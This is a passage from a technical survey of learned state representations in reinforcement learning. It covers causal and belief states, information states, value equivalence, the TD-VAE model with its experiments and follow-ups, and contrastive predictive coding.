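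Littman and colleagues hoped that a model with such a state would be easier to learn than one with hidden states, because every number in the state refers to something the agent could check. They left the learning to later work. They also suggested tests that predict the outcome of an option, such as following a wall to the next doorway. A state built from these tests would consist of jumpy predictions.

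### Grouping pasts by their futures

Physicists developed a similar idea in computational mechanics, a theory of patterns in random processes. To keep only the differences between pasts that matter for prediction, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two pasts in the same group if each possible future has the same probability after either past. Each group is a causal state. A digit that started at column 3 and one that started at column 10 are in the same causal state once both are at column 14 and moving right.

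One way to construct the groups is to begin with pasts that agree about the next observation, split them where they disagree about the next two, and continue with longer futures. In the example with the squares, one float and two floats begin in the same group and separate at the second stage. Since every further float changes the future again, five squares produce an infinite number of causal states. (Shalizi and Crutchfield's theory covers processes without actions. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) uses a later extension, the ε-transducer, which adds inputs.)

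Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states are sufficient and that the past and future are independent given the causal state, which chaining requires. They also proved that no other state that predicts equally well needs less memory. Any other such state makes extra distinctions that don't help predict the future. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning researchers arrived at the same idea through belief states and predictive state representations.

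A sufficient state can still distinguish between equivalent pasts, as the complete history does. These extra distinctions slow learning, because the model has to relearn after one past what it already learned after an equivalent one. Teoh and colleagues tested for such distinctions in transformers trained on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should lead to the same continuation. An ordinary transformer gave identical continuations in 65% of such cases, and one also trained to predict its own next state did so in 71%.

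The improvement is small, and both models score far below the 100% that a true street map would, although both scored 100% on predicting a legal next turn. The extra training helped more when the researchers forced the models to take random detours, raising the share of valid routes from 85% to 95%. A rival method that predicts several tokens ahead also reached 95%.

### What the agent knows and how the world might be

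The word "state" often refers to either a belief state, which describes what the agent knows, or a sampled latent state, which describes one way the world might be. When the cleaner starts up in one of two identical corridors, its belief state covers both corridors, while a sampled latent state places it in only one, such as the left.

The two are sufficient in different senses. A belief state $b_t$ is a function of the past and predicts exactly what the past predicts. A sample $z_t$ contains more than the past reveals, because drawing it adds a guess about which corridor it is. Given that guess, the past has nothing to add, so the sample has the Markov property. Gregor and colleagues connect the two by averaging:

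$$p(\text{future} \mid h_t) = \int p(z_t \mid h_t)\; p(\text{future} \mid z_t)\; dz_t.$$

The model computes a code for the belief state from the observations, samples a latent state from it and rolls that state forward. The transition model $p(z_{t+k} \mid z_t)$ takes one possible state of the world as its input. Averaging the vectors for the two corridors might give a vector that represents no real place. If a sample represents the left corridor instead, the whole rollout stays consistent with starting there, and if the red rug is in that corridor, it appears in every rollout that starts there. Repeating the process with new samples shows the range of possible futures.

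The digit example shows what goes wrong without a sample. Suppose the model has seen only one frame, with the digit at column 14, so the direction is unknown. A program that draws the direction once and then makes four jumps ends at column 30 or column −2. The mean is 14 and the standard deviation is 16, which is the correct uncertainty. If the program draws a new direction at every jump, the mean is still 14, but the standard deviation is only 8 and the most likely result is column 14, where the digit can't be.

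In a small problem, the program does not need to sample. For the five squares, it can store the probability of each square and calculate how a float changes all five probabilities. This is rarely practical for a latent state learned from images.

A planner that finds the best route separately for each sample wrongly assumes that the cleaner's corridor is already known. It has to score the same plan or policy across many samples, and let the cleaner's choices depend only on what it will have observed by the time it makes them.

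### No state holds more than the past reveals

A state that "encodes the future" doesn't contain the events to come. It contains the information from the past that changes their probabilities. If someone is about to toss a fair coin, a sufficient state gives heads a probability of one half, and no amount of training can improve on that. Shalizi and Crutchfield express the limit in terms of entropy $H$, which measures uncertainty in bits:

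$$H[\text{future} \mid \text{state}] \;\ge\; H[\text{future} \mid \text{past}].$$

Any state computed from the past leaves at least as much uncertainty about the future as the past itself does, and a sufficient state leaves exactly as much. After a long series of floats, the right prediction for a reset is close to 0.2, even though the agent is on one definite square.

A sampled rollout can look more certain than the model's prediction. If digits sometimes turn around at random, each rollout will show them turning at particular moments, but the model samples those moments at random, so only the frequency of turns over many rollouts is a prediction.

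### Dropping what no decision depends on

A fully sufficient state has to hold a great deal of information. If a television is on in the living room, a sufficient state for the cleaner has to record everything that helps to predict the programme, although none of it affects the dust. A model of limited size might use much of its capacity to predict the television.

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, show how much a state can leave out without affecting decisions. They require it to predict two things as well as the whole history would, for any action:

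- the expected reward at the next step
- the probabilities of its own next value

They call a state that meets both conditions an information state and prove that planning with it is as good as planning with the whole history. An information state need not predict the observations, so it can ignore the television if the television has no effect on the reward or on the rest of the flat.

Neither condition would work alone. A state that is always zero predicts itself perfectly, which is an extreme case of collapse, where states become easy to predict by losing the information that matters. The reward condition prevents collapse only where rewards differ. If a cleaner is rewarded only in the kitchen and has never been there, its data can't rule out the all-zero state. A state trained this way is also tied to its reward, as a value function is, so it may have discarded the position of a toy that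 the owner later asks for.

Dropping information that matters can greatly reduce an agent's reward. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example in which an agent walks along an endless row of cells. In every cell, one of two actions earns 1 point and moves the agent forward, while the other loses 1 point and sends it back to the start. The agent sees only the colour of its cell, and it can't tell from the colour alone which action is right. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed rule from colours to actions earns a discounted total of about 4.0. An agent that counts its steps always knows which cell it is in and can earn 10.

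Learned states meet the two conditions only approximately. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the predicted reward and $\delta$ the largest distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. For discounted rewards, Subramanian and colleagues' argument limits the loss, compared with the best policy that uses the whole history, to

$$2\,\frac{\varepsilon + \gamma \rho\, \delta}{1-\gamma},$$

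where $\rho$ measures how strongly the estimated value can differ between states. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.95, so that no policy can earn more than 20. If the model's rewards are within 0.01 and each prediction puts at most 1% of the probability in the wrong place, the bound on the loss can still be as high as 8. Real losses are usually much smaller, since the bound assumes the worst at every step. Even so, it offers little reassurance. *AURA* (2026) applies the same two conditions to the compressed memory of robot policies.

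With ten-step jumps, the denominator in this calculation rises from 0.05 to $1-\gamma^{10}$, or 0.40, because fewer predictions follow one another. But $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are then the errors of a whole jump. The comparison is also with a weaker baseline, the best policy that decides only once every ten steps.

### Models that only get the values right

A different relaxation concerns the transition model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that a planner performs with a model, the Bellman update. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, the update is

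$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big],$$

the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every combination of the two. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can't tell the models apart.

A value-equivalent model can be quite wrong about the world. Suppose that driving through a doorway takes the cleaner to the left or right side of the kitchen with equal probability, and that the left side has a value of 0 and the right side 10. A model that always sends the cleaner to the hall, which has a value of 5, gives the correct expected value under this value function, even though the cleaner never actually ends up in the hall. Adding a second function that assigns 1 to both sides of the kitchen and 0 to the hall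 exposes the error, because the true expected value is then 1 and the model's is 0.

Grimm and colleagues prove that every policy or function the planner adds can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains, though this can take many. With 100 states and four actions, a transition model has 39,600 free parameters. According to their formula, ten independent value functions, each combined with four suitable policies, can leave up to 36,000 of these undetermined.

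That freedom is useful when the model is too small to describe everything. In two small grid tasks and a pole-balancing task, Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and in the grid tasks their lead was largest when the models were smallest. Grimm and colleagues also argue that roughly this principle explains MuZero's success.

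The principle also applies to jumps, because a Bellman update can span $n$ steps. A jumpy model then needs to be accurate about little more than the accumulated reward and the expected value at the landing point. But the paper assumes that the agent already has a full state, and covers only which errors in the transition model are acceptable. It leaves open whether the same training would also produce a good state from raw observations.

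The drawback is greatest for a planner that receives new goals. A cleaner that may have to collect dust today, fetch a toy tomorrow and avoid the cat next week needs a model that is right for many value functions, including some that nobody has thought of yet. The more value functions the designer wants to cover, the closer the model must come to predicting everything in the flat that the cleaner might need.

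## Training a state by linking two distant moments

A cleaner that may get new goals at any time cannot rely on one reward function to shape its state, so it must learn the state from its observations. The Temporal Difference Variational Auto-Encoder (TD-VAE), which Gregor and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019, learns from pairs of moments in the same recording. From each pair it learns a belief about the present, a latent state, and a jump from the earlier moment to the later one. Its training objective modifies the evidence lower bound, a standard tool for learning latent states.

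### The evidence lower bound

A latent-variable model generates data in two steps. It draws a latent state $z$ from a prior $p(z)$, then draws an observation $x$ from a decoder $p(x \mid z)$. Training should make the real observations probable under the model, which means raising $\log p(x)$. But $p(x)$ sums the contributions of every possible latent state, and a program can't calculate that sum exactly when the state is a long vector and the decoder is a neural network.

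A variational auto-encoder (VAE) adds a second network, the encoder, which takes the observation and outputs a guess $q(z \mid x)$ about the latent state behind it. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, give the resulting bound, which a program can estimate from samples:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

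The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO ("evidence" is another name for $p(x)$). Its first term measures how well the guessed states reproduce the observation. The second subtracts a penalty for moving away from the distribution the model assigned to the states before the observation. The two sides differ by the KL divergence from the guess to the correct distribution, $p(z \mid x)$, so raising the bound tends to improve both the model and the guess.

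Suppose the cleaner starts in the left or right corridor with equal probability, and a blurred red patch appears in 80% of images from the left corridor and 20% of those from the right. The probability of an image with a red patch is then 0.5, and its logarithm is −1 bit. Given such an image, the correct probability for "left" is 0.8. If the encoder gives this answer, the first term is −0.72 and the penalty subtracted from it is 0.28, so the bound is −1, equal to the log probability. The bound drops to −1.32 if the encoder ignores the image and answers 50:50, or if it is certain of the left corridor.

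### Filtering, smoothing and a leak

There are two ways to infer a latent state for each frame of a video. Filtering uses only the frames up to the present, $p(z_t \mid x_{\le t})$. Smoothing uses the whole recording, including later frames, $p(z_t \mid x_{1:T})$. If a clear view of the rug at step 30 shows which corridor the cleaner is in, smoothing places it in the left corridor from step 1, while filtering leaves its location uncertain until step 30. An agent that has to act can only filter, and the filtering distribution is its belief state.

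The ordinary way to train a latent model on video is to apply the bound to the whole sequence:

$$\log p(x_{1:T}) \ge \mathbb{E}_q \sum_t \bigg[\log p(x_t \mid z_t) - \log \frac{q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, b_t)}{p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})}\bigg].$$

Here $b_t$ is the memory of a recurrent network, a fixed-size vector that the network updates as it reads each frame. The formula doesn't require $b_t$ to encode the belief state, because the encoder also receives $z_{t-1}$, the latent state sampled one step earlier. Once a sampled state contains "left corridor", the encoder can copy this from one sample to the next, and the recurrent network can drop the rug from its memory without penalty.

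Information about the past leaks into the sampled states, so $b_t$ alone no longer determines the belief. To recover the belief, a program would have to sample many chains of states from the start of the recording. Gregor and colleagues designed their model to avoid this problem.

Removing $z_{t-1}$ from the encoder stops the leak, but the program then samples each state independently of the one before. While the corridor is uncertain, the cleaner may be on the left in one sample and on the right in the next, so the transition model learns that the cleaner can pass through walls.

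Bayer and colleagues found a further problem with encoders that see only the past. During training, such an encoder must make the same guess for every way the recording might continue. The correct belief is the average of the smoothing distributions for those continuations. But the guess that maximizes the ordinary bound is proportional to their geometric average, which is high only where all the distributions are high.

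Suppose we see a sliding digit in a single frame, and later frames will show that its speed is near +1 or near −1. If each smoothing distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correct belief has two peaks, near +1 and −1. The best guess under the ordinary bound has one peak at zero, also with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it assigns almost all its probability to the digit being nearly still.

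This can make the learned model worse. Bayer and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits that arrived one row of pixels at a time. The bound on the log-likelihood was −88.45 with an encoder that used the whole image and −98.99 with one that used only the rows so far. On recordings of motorway traffic, letting the encoder for the first state use the first seven measurements removed most of the damage. The problem does not arise when the environment is deterministic or each observation reveals the state. Bayer and colleagues suspect that such cases are too common in the usual benchmarks, which would help explain why PlaNet does well with an encoder that uses only the observations so far.

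### A bound on two neighbouring states

TD-VAE avoids both the leak and the independent samples by treating the recording as a series of separate predictions:

$$\log p(x_{1:T}) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

For each term, the program infers only two latent states, the one at the new frame and the one just before it. The evidence lower bound becomes

$$\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \ge \mathbb{E}_q\bigg[\log \frac{p(z_{t-1}, z_t, x_t \mid x_{<t})}{q(z_{t-1}, z_t \mid x_{\le t})}\bigg].$$

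The Markov property splits the numerator into three factors:

$$p(z_{t-1}, z_t, x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \underbrace{p(z_{t-1} \mid x_{<t})}_{\text{earlier state}}\; \underbrace{p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})}_{\text{transition}}\; \underbrace{p(x_t \mid z_t)}_{\text{frame}}.$$

The guess $q$ can be split in either order, and Gregor and colleagues start with the later state:

$$q(z_{t-1}, z_t \mid x_{\le t}) = q(z_t \mid x_{\le t})\; q(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x_{\le t}).$$

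Two of these factors, $p(z_{t-1} \mid x_{<t})$ and $q(z_t \mid x_{\le t})$, are distributions over the current state given the frames so far, one for time $t-1$ and the other for time $t$. A single network, $p_B(z_t \mid b_t)$, can therefore produce both, with $b_t$ again coming from a recurrent network. This closes the leak because $p_B$ has no access to an earlier sample, so any information from past frames about $z_t$ has to be in $b_t$.

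The split also removes the problem that Bayer and colleagues describe, at least for neighbouring frames, because the bound covers one new frame at a time and the correct guess for that frame doesn't depend on later ones. The earlier belief is also the second argument of a KL divergence in the loss, so its best value is the plain average of the possible distributions, which is what a belief state should be.

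### One training step with distant moments

Nothing in the formula depends on the two states being neighbours. Gregor and colleagues replace $t-1$ and $t$ with two moments $t_1 < t_2$ and minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{-\log p_D(x_{t_2} \mid z_{t_2})}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\log p_B(z_{t_2} \mid b_{t_2}) - \log p_T(z_{t_2} \mid z_{t_1})}_{\text{jump}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_S(z_{t_1} \mid z_{t_2}, b_{t_1}, b_{t_2}) \,\|\, p_B(z_{t_1} \mid b_{t_1})\big)}_{\text{hindsight}}\Big].$$

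The subscripts stand for decoder ($D$), belief ($B$), transition ($T$) and smoothing ($S$). For a digit that is at column 10 at $t_1$ and moves right for four steps, one training step works as follows:

1. The recurrent network reads the frames in order and produces the belief codes $b_{t_1}$ and $b_{t_2}$.
2. The program samples $z_{t_2}$ from the later belief, for example "column 14, moving right".
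3. The smoothing network takes this sample and both belief codes, and the program samples $z_{t_1}$ from its output, for example "column 10, moving right". This is inference with hindsight, because it uses what happened after $t_1$.
4. The decoder turns $z_{t_2}$ into an image, and the reconstruction term compares it with the real frame.
5. The transition network predicts a distribution for the later state from $z_{t_1}$, and the jump term checks how much probability it gave to the $z_{t_2}$ from step 2.
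6. The hindsight term measures how far the smoothing network's answer lies from the earlier belief, which had only the frames up to $t_1$.

The program then adjusts all the networks together to reduce the sum. The jump term compares the probabilities that the later belief and the jump assign to the same sampled state. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the term is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits.

The state keeps the digit's direction of motion because every moment is the earlier one in some pairs and the later one in others. When a moment is the earlier one, its state has to predict where the digit goes next, so it must include the direction. The same state is the target of a jump in other pairs, so the jump has to predict the direction along with the column. Reconstruction alone would not keep the direction in the state.

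Gregor and colleagues chose the gap between the two moments uniformly at random, from 1 to 4 steps for moving digits and from 1 to 40 in a simulated 3D world. The recurrent network must still process every frame in between, but the transition and smoothing networks run once per pair, however long the gap is.

For neighbouring frames, the loss terms add up to a bound on the probability of the whole recording. With larger gaps, the jumpy loss only approximates such a bound, because the later belief contains information from skipped frames that the decoder never has to reproduce.

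### Learning from hindsight

Gregor and colleagues explain the smoothing step with a closed box that contains either object A or object B. Nobody swaps the objects, so the correct transition leaves the contents unchanged. Someone opens the box between $t_1$ and $t_2$ and finds B. If the program sampled the state at $t_1$ from the belief at $t_1$, it would draw A half the time, and the transition network would have to learn that A can turn into B. Sampling the state at $t_2$ first and then inferring the state at $t_1$ from it gives B at both times.

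Suppose a third of the training pairs lie before the opening, a third lie on either side of it and a third lie after it. Without hindsight, the two sampled states agree in half of the first group, half of the second and all of the third, which makes two thirds overall. The best transition the learner can find then swaps the objects in one jump out of three. The table gives the average sum of the jump and hindsight terms, in bits:

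| Pair of moments | With hindsight | Without hindsight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both before the opening | 0 | 0.08 |
| One before, one after | 1 | 1.08 |
| Both after the opening | 0 | 0.58 |

No model can avoid the one bit in the middle row, because it is the surprise of finding out what is in the box. With hindsight, this bit comes from the gap between "certainly B" and the earlier 50:50 belief, and the transition can stay correct. In the first row, the hindsight term is also one bit, but the jump term is −1 bit and cancels it, because the jump predicts the sampled object with certainty while the later belief gives it a probability of only one half.

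Every hindsight answer in this recording is B, but other recordings with the same beginning show A. Across all of them, the best belief before the opening is 50:50, so the earlier belief doesn't learn to predict B.

### Rolling forward, and the link to temporal-difference learning

At test time, the program samples one latent state from the current belief and applies the transition network to it repeatedly. It does not use the smoothing network, because no later information is available, and it uses the decoder only to display the result.

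A user can choose the length of each jump if the transition network receives the length of the gap as an input. Gregor and colleagues gave the network this input in their second test, on an oscillating signal. In their experiment with digits, the network did not receive it, so each jump covered a random distance from 1 to 4 steps, and a planner using that model could not tell when a predicted state would occur.

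The name refers to temporal-difference learning because the later belief serves as a training target for the earlier one. The analogy is closest for events after $t_2$. A model trained on gaps of up to 4 steps can learn to keep a fact that matters 40 steps later, because each state is trained to predict the content of a state up to 4 steps later, and the fact can pass back through ten or more of these links.

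TD-VAE differs from ordinary TD learning in other respects. It has no reward and no discount factor. Ordinary TD learning also treats the later estimate as a fixed target, while the TD-VAE loss changes both beliefs and can fall if the later state becomes easier to predict. This creates some pressure to drop information, which the reconstruction term and the later jumps have to counteract. TD-VAE also does not use bootstrapping to lengthen its jumps, so a single jump never spans more than the largest gap in training. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) reports that a VAE trained on a true bootstrapped target was very unstable and would probably need careful tuning for long horizons.

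### Experiments without jumps: MiniPacman

Only one experiment compares TD-VAE's likelihood with that of other models, and it uses neighbouring frames. The experiment is set in MiniPacman, a small maze game in which the player eats food and avoids a ghost. Gregor and colleagues show the models only a small window around the player, so a good belief has to include which parts of the maze the player has already cleared and where the ghost might be.

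Both baselines were state-space models trained with the ordinary bound. One baseline's encoder received the previous sampled state, which allows the leak, while the other's received only the recurrent memory. The estimated negative log-likelihood on test sequences (lower is better) was 0.0553 for TD-VAE, 0.0962 for the baseline that received the previous state and 0.1678 for the one that did not.

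The order of the two baselines fits the argument above. Simply cutting off the previous sample yields a belief code but greatly reduces accuracy, while TD-VAE gets the belief code without that loss. The result supports the two-state bound but provides no evidence about jumping.

### Digits and a noisy oscillator

Each moving-digit sequence had 20 frames, with one handwritten digit sliding left or right. The latent state consisted of 16 numbers and the belief code of 50. In the sample rollouts shown, the digit skipped ahead by more than one pixel at a time, kept its shape and continued in the same direction, so the latent state must have included the direction. Gregor and colleagues don't report how often a digit turned round or changed into another.

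The next test used a signal with one number per step, a noisy measurement of the position of an oscillator such as a weight on a spring. Frequency, starting position and starting speed varied between sequences, and random disturbances gradually made the phase unpredictable. Predicting only the measurement 100 steps ahead would be almost useless, since a single measurement doesn't show the frequency or the size of the swings. A good state should contain both, even when the exact position can no longer be predicted.

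Each sequence had 200 steps, and the model trained on gaps of up to 120 steps. It used two layers of latent variables because position and speed are correlated, and a single layer of independent bell curves cannot represent that correlation. In the test, the model made one jump of 20 or 100 steps from its belief at step 60, then rolled forward for 20 single steps to show what the resulting state contained. The swings had the correct frequency and size after both jumps. The position was accurate after the 20-step jump but less so after the 100-step jump, when noise had made it unpredictable anyway.

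This is a better test than the digits because only part of the correct answer can be known. But the evidence is again a set of plots. The experiment also doesn't include a step-by-step model with the same memory for comparison, so it doesn't show whether one jump of 100 steps was more accurate than 100 single steps.

### Remembering which frequency was higher

A variant of the oscillator tested the belief code. The signal had one random frequency for the first 10 steps, a second for the next 10 and a third for the following 100. In the last 20 steps, its frequency was one of two fixed values, depending on whether the first frequency had been higher than the second. To predict the end of the sequence, a model had to compare the first two frequencies and remember the result through 100 steps that it did not help predict.

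Gregor and colleagues trained two recurrent networks of the same design, one with the TD-VAE loss and the other to predict the next measurement. They then trained a simple classifier to read the final frequency from the belief code just before the last stretch began. Over 20 runs, the classifier was more accurate with the TD-VAE code. The advantage grew when the middle stretch was longer or the recurrent network was smaller.

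Next-step prediction could in theory produce the same memory, because a perfect next-step predictor needs it at step 120. In practice, the comparison helps with only a few of the 140 predictions, and a small network can lower its error more by using its capacity on the others. With TD-VAE, the loss for any pair that spans the boundary between the third and fourth stretches is lower when the earlier state contains the answer.

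### Several futures in a 3D world

The last experiment used video from an agent solving tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments. The model was much larger, with 16 layers of latent variables, and the gaps ranged from 1 to 40 steps.

The researchers drew three latent states from a single belief, and all three decoded to nearly the same image of the present. They then made five jumps from each latent state. The resulting scenes were similar across jumps from the same latent state but differed between latent states. Much of the uncertainty about the future was therefore already in the choice of latent state, as it should be if each latent state represents one way the world might be. The pictures can't show whether the model gave each future the right probability.

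In four rollouts from a second version with gaps of 1 to 5 steps, the camera moved forward and into corridors faster than the real agent did.

None of these models could predict the effect of a chosen future action. The recurrent network can take past actions as input, but the transition $p_T(z_{t_2} \mid z_{t_1})$ has no input for future ones. A rollout therefore shows what tends to follow under the behaviour in the training data. A cleaner could use such a model to predict where it will probably be in a minute, but not to compare turning left with turning right. Gregor and colleagues studied the model alone and left planning and reinforcement learning to future work.

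### What later researchers kept

The first follow-up came from DeepMind within a year. *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (Gregor, Rezende and colleagues, 2019) kept the recurrent belief code and the training on distant frames, but replaced the jumpy transition between two sampled states with a second recurrent network, SimCore, which starts from the belief code and moves forward one step at a time. SimCore receives the agent's actions but no images, and training evaluates its predictions at a few random moments, typically up to 4 to 32 steps ahead.

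SimCore can therefore respond to actions, but it needs one evaluation per step. Its forward simulation is also deterministic. Randomness enters only when a separate network generates the image, so no sampled latent state keeps a rollout consistent with one possible world. The researchers trained the belief code together with a reinforcement-learning agent, which then learned from less experience than a strong agent without a model. Adding the model reduced running speed by 20 to 40%. As with TD-VAE, the researchers didn't use the model for planning.

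In *Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs*, Gangwani, Lehman and colleagues (2019) objected to learning the belief separately from the task. Their agents had to copy an expert's movements in simulated locomotion tasks with incomplete observations, and a belief code trained jointly with the policy gave better results than one trained in advance. But the separately trained code learned by predicting the next observation, so the comparison doesn't test the TD-VAE loss. Joint training could make the code collapse to a constant, so they added predictions of past and future observations several steps away.

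The fullest reuse of TD-VAE was in story generation. In *A Temporal Variational Model for Story Generation*, Wilmot and Keller (2021) treated each sentence as one observation and trained TD-VAE to jump one to five sentences ahead. A separate network turned the sentences into vectors, and Wilmot and Keller had to prevent the TD-VAE loss from changing those vectors because it would have made them degenerate. The original model doesn't have this problem with images because the pixels it must reconstruct are fixed.

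In one test, the language model GPT-2 wrote a replacement for one sentence in each of 400 stories, and the models had to find it. TD-VAE ranked the replacement among the ten least likely sentences in 55.6% of stories, compared with 37.9% for a transformer, 30.3% for a recurrent network and 18.8% for random choice. When two sentences were swapped instead, TD-VAE barely led, with 49.6% against 47.3% for GPT-2 alone. The transformer and the recurrent network were trained only to predict the next sentence, so TD-VAE's gains over them could come from its longer-range predictions, its probabilistic state or both.

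Wilmot and Keller then used TD-VAE's jumps to generate stories. When TD-VAE only chose among sentences that GPT-2 had proposed, human judges preferred the stories to plain GPT-2's and rated them about as highly as those from a simpler method that also ranked sentences. When the predicted states guided GPT-2 directly, as a plan for the coming sentences, the stories were no better than plain GPT-2's and less fluent. They also contained fewer different nouns, scoring 2.07 on the researchers' measure against 2.48 for plain GPT-2 and 4.08 for human authors. Wilmot and Keller suspect that the model had learned to expect more text like the text so far, which is often a good prediction but a poor plan for a story.

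*Temporal Difference Variational Auto-Encoder (TD-VAE) (Implemented using PyTorch)*, by xqding, is an independent implementation of the original model, and anyone can run it.

Nobody can say how far a learned belief code is from the correct belief, a weakness that none of this work resolved. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (Tan and Xu, 2026) treats the error of learned variational filters as difficult to control and instead uses a particle filter, which represents the belief by a set of sampled states. After each action, the program moves every sample forward with the learned transition model, weights it by how well it explains the new observation, and draws a new set according to the weights. Under strong assumptions about the environment, the error shrinks at a known rate as the number of samples grows, and Tan and Xu can include it in a guarantee for the whole agent.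 Their transition model predicts one step at a time, so the agent does not make jumps.

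## What long-range prediction puts into a representation

In the TD-VAE frequency test, a network trained on distant moments retained an early fact better than one of the same design trained to predict the next measurement. How far ahead a network is trained to predict can therefore change what its state contains, whether or not the finished model makes jumps. Researchers have tested this in speech, simulated worlds and text, usually by training a small separate network, called a probe, to read a known fact from the learned state.

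### Why neighbouring moments teach so little

Suppose the brightness of the cleaner's camera image is the sum of two independent parts, each with variance 1. The room's lighting changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.99 from one step to the next, and passing shadows change quickly, with a correlation of 0.9. An image shows only the sum, so a model needs memory to tell the parts apart. Without memory, it can only scale the current brightness. Knowing both parts lowers the squared error of a prediction $k$ steps ahead by

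$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(0.99^k - 0.9^k\big)^2.$$

| Steps ahead | Error if the model knows both parts | Extra error if it knows only the sum |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.87 | 0.07 |
| 300 | 2.00 | 0.001 |

For predictions one step ahead, multiplying the current brightness by 0.945 works almost as well as knowing both parts, so the memory has little benefit in training. The benefit is about 60 times larger at 25 steps, but by 300 steps the lighting itself has become unpredictable and the memory no longer helps.

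In theory, perfect one-step prediction with a self-updating memory can produce a sufficient state. But Gregor and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper on SimCore that in a realistic video, the last few frames almost determine the next one. The training signal that reaches the older contents of the memory is then close to zero, so training does little to make the network store a map of the building.

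### Picking the right future from a line-up

An influential way of using distant targets came from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) doesn't generate the future. It gives the network one true future moment and several wrong ones from elsewhere in the data, and trains it to pick the true one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp(z_{t+k}^\top W_k\, c_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(z_j^\top W_k\, c_t)}\right].$$

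Here $c_t$ is the memory of a recurrent network, $z_{t+k}$ is the encoded true moment, and the sum runs over all $N$ candidates. Each distance $k$ has its own matrix $W_k$. With eight candidates, random guessing gives a loss of 3 bits. If the average loss falls to 1 bit, the state and the future moment must share at least 2 bits of information. The network doesn't need to encode details that don't help identify the true moment, such as noise in the recording.

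For speech, van den Oord and colleagues used 10-millisecond steps. After training, they used a linear probe to identify the current speech sound from 41 possibilities.

| Steps predicted | Accuracy of the probe |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 28.5% |
| 4 | 57.6% |
| 8 | 63.6% |
| 12 | 64.6% |
| 16 | 63.8% |

An untrained network scored 27.6%, so learning to predict 20 milliseconds ahead taught a network almost nothing about speech sounds. A network trained on the correct labels reached 74.6%. Predicting 8 steps ahead gave most of the benefit, and the drop at 16 is too small to mean much.

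Accuracy also depended on the choice of wrong candidates, falling from 64.6% to 57.3% when none of them came from the same recording. A plausible reason is that the network could then reject many candidates by the speaker's voice alone, without tracking what the person was saying. In an extreme case, called slow-feature collapse, a state keeps only features that never change.

Van den Oord and colleagues also added CPC to a reinforcement-learning agent in DeepMind Lab, with targets up to 30 steps away. The agent improved on four of five tasks, but not on a laser-tag game that the researchers suspect required no memory.

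### Position, path and objects

*Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, 2018) examined what information the states of such agents contain. It compared three training objectives: predicting the next frame, CPC, and a version of CPC that also receives the actions between the present and the target. The data came from random movement in four DeepMind Lab environments. The study then tested whether probes could recover the agent's position and direction, its past path and the locations of objects from the states, without letting the probes' errors affect those states.

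The table gives the probe's loss for position and direction (lower is better). Both contrastive columns use the version with actions.

| Environment | Next frame | Contrastive, 1 step | Contrastive, up to 30 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Room, fixed objects | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Room, random objects | 0.52 | 2.27 | 0.69 |
| Maze | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Natural terrain | 1.83 | 3.35 | 1.59 |

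Longer prediction more than halved the loss of the contrastive method in every environment. But predicting just the next frame did as well as the long-range method, or better, in the three simpler environments. A frame predictor has to reproduce the whole image, so it has to retain the details that reveal a small movement. The long-range method did better only in the natural terrain, and that margin is uncertain because there were two training runs per setting.

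In the maze and the room with random objects, no method stored much about where the objects were, even when it predicted far ahead. Guo and colleagues suspected that the objects had too little effect on what the agent would see later. To check, they built two versions of a small room. Touching an object sent the agent back to its starting place in the first version and did nothing in the second. The 30-step method with actions had a loss for object positions of 0.086 in the first version and 0.164 in the second. In the first version, the state also kept information about the objects after the agent had turned away. Predicting distant observations therefore helps the state store lasting facts only if those facts change later observations.

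These states also represented uncertainty, as belief states should. In a small grid world, the probe's output was spread over many squares until the agent saw a wall at step 32. It then narrowed to three neighbouring squares, and about 20 steps later to one.

A successful probe doesn't always show that the information is in the state. In the room with fixed objects, the probe located the objects well no matter which objective was used to train the state, probably because the probe itself had memorized their positions.

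*Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) later made CPC with actions part of a full world model. It conditions the contrastive predictions on upcoming actions to improve both the model's accuracy and its representations.

### Maps that did not raise the score

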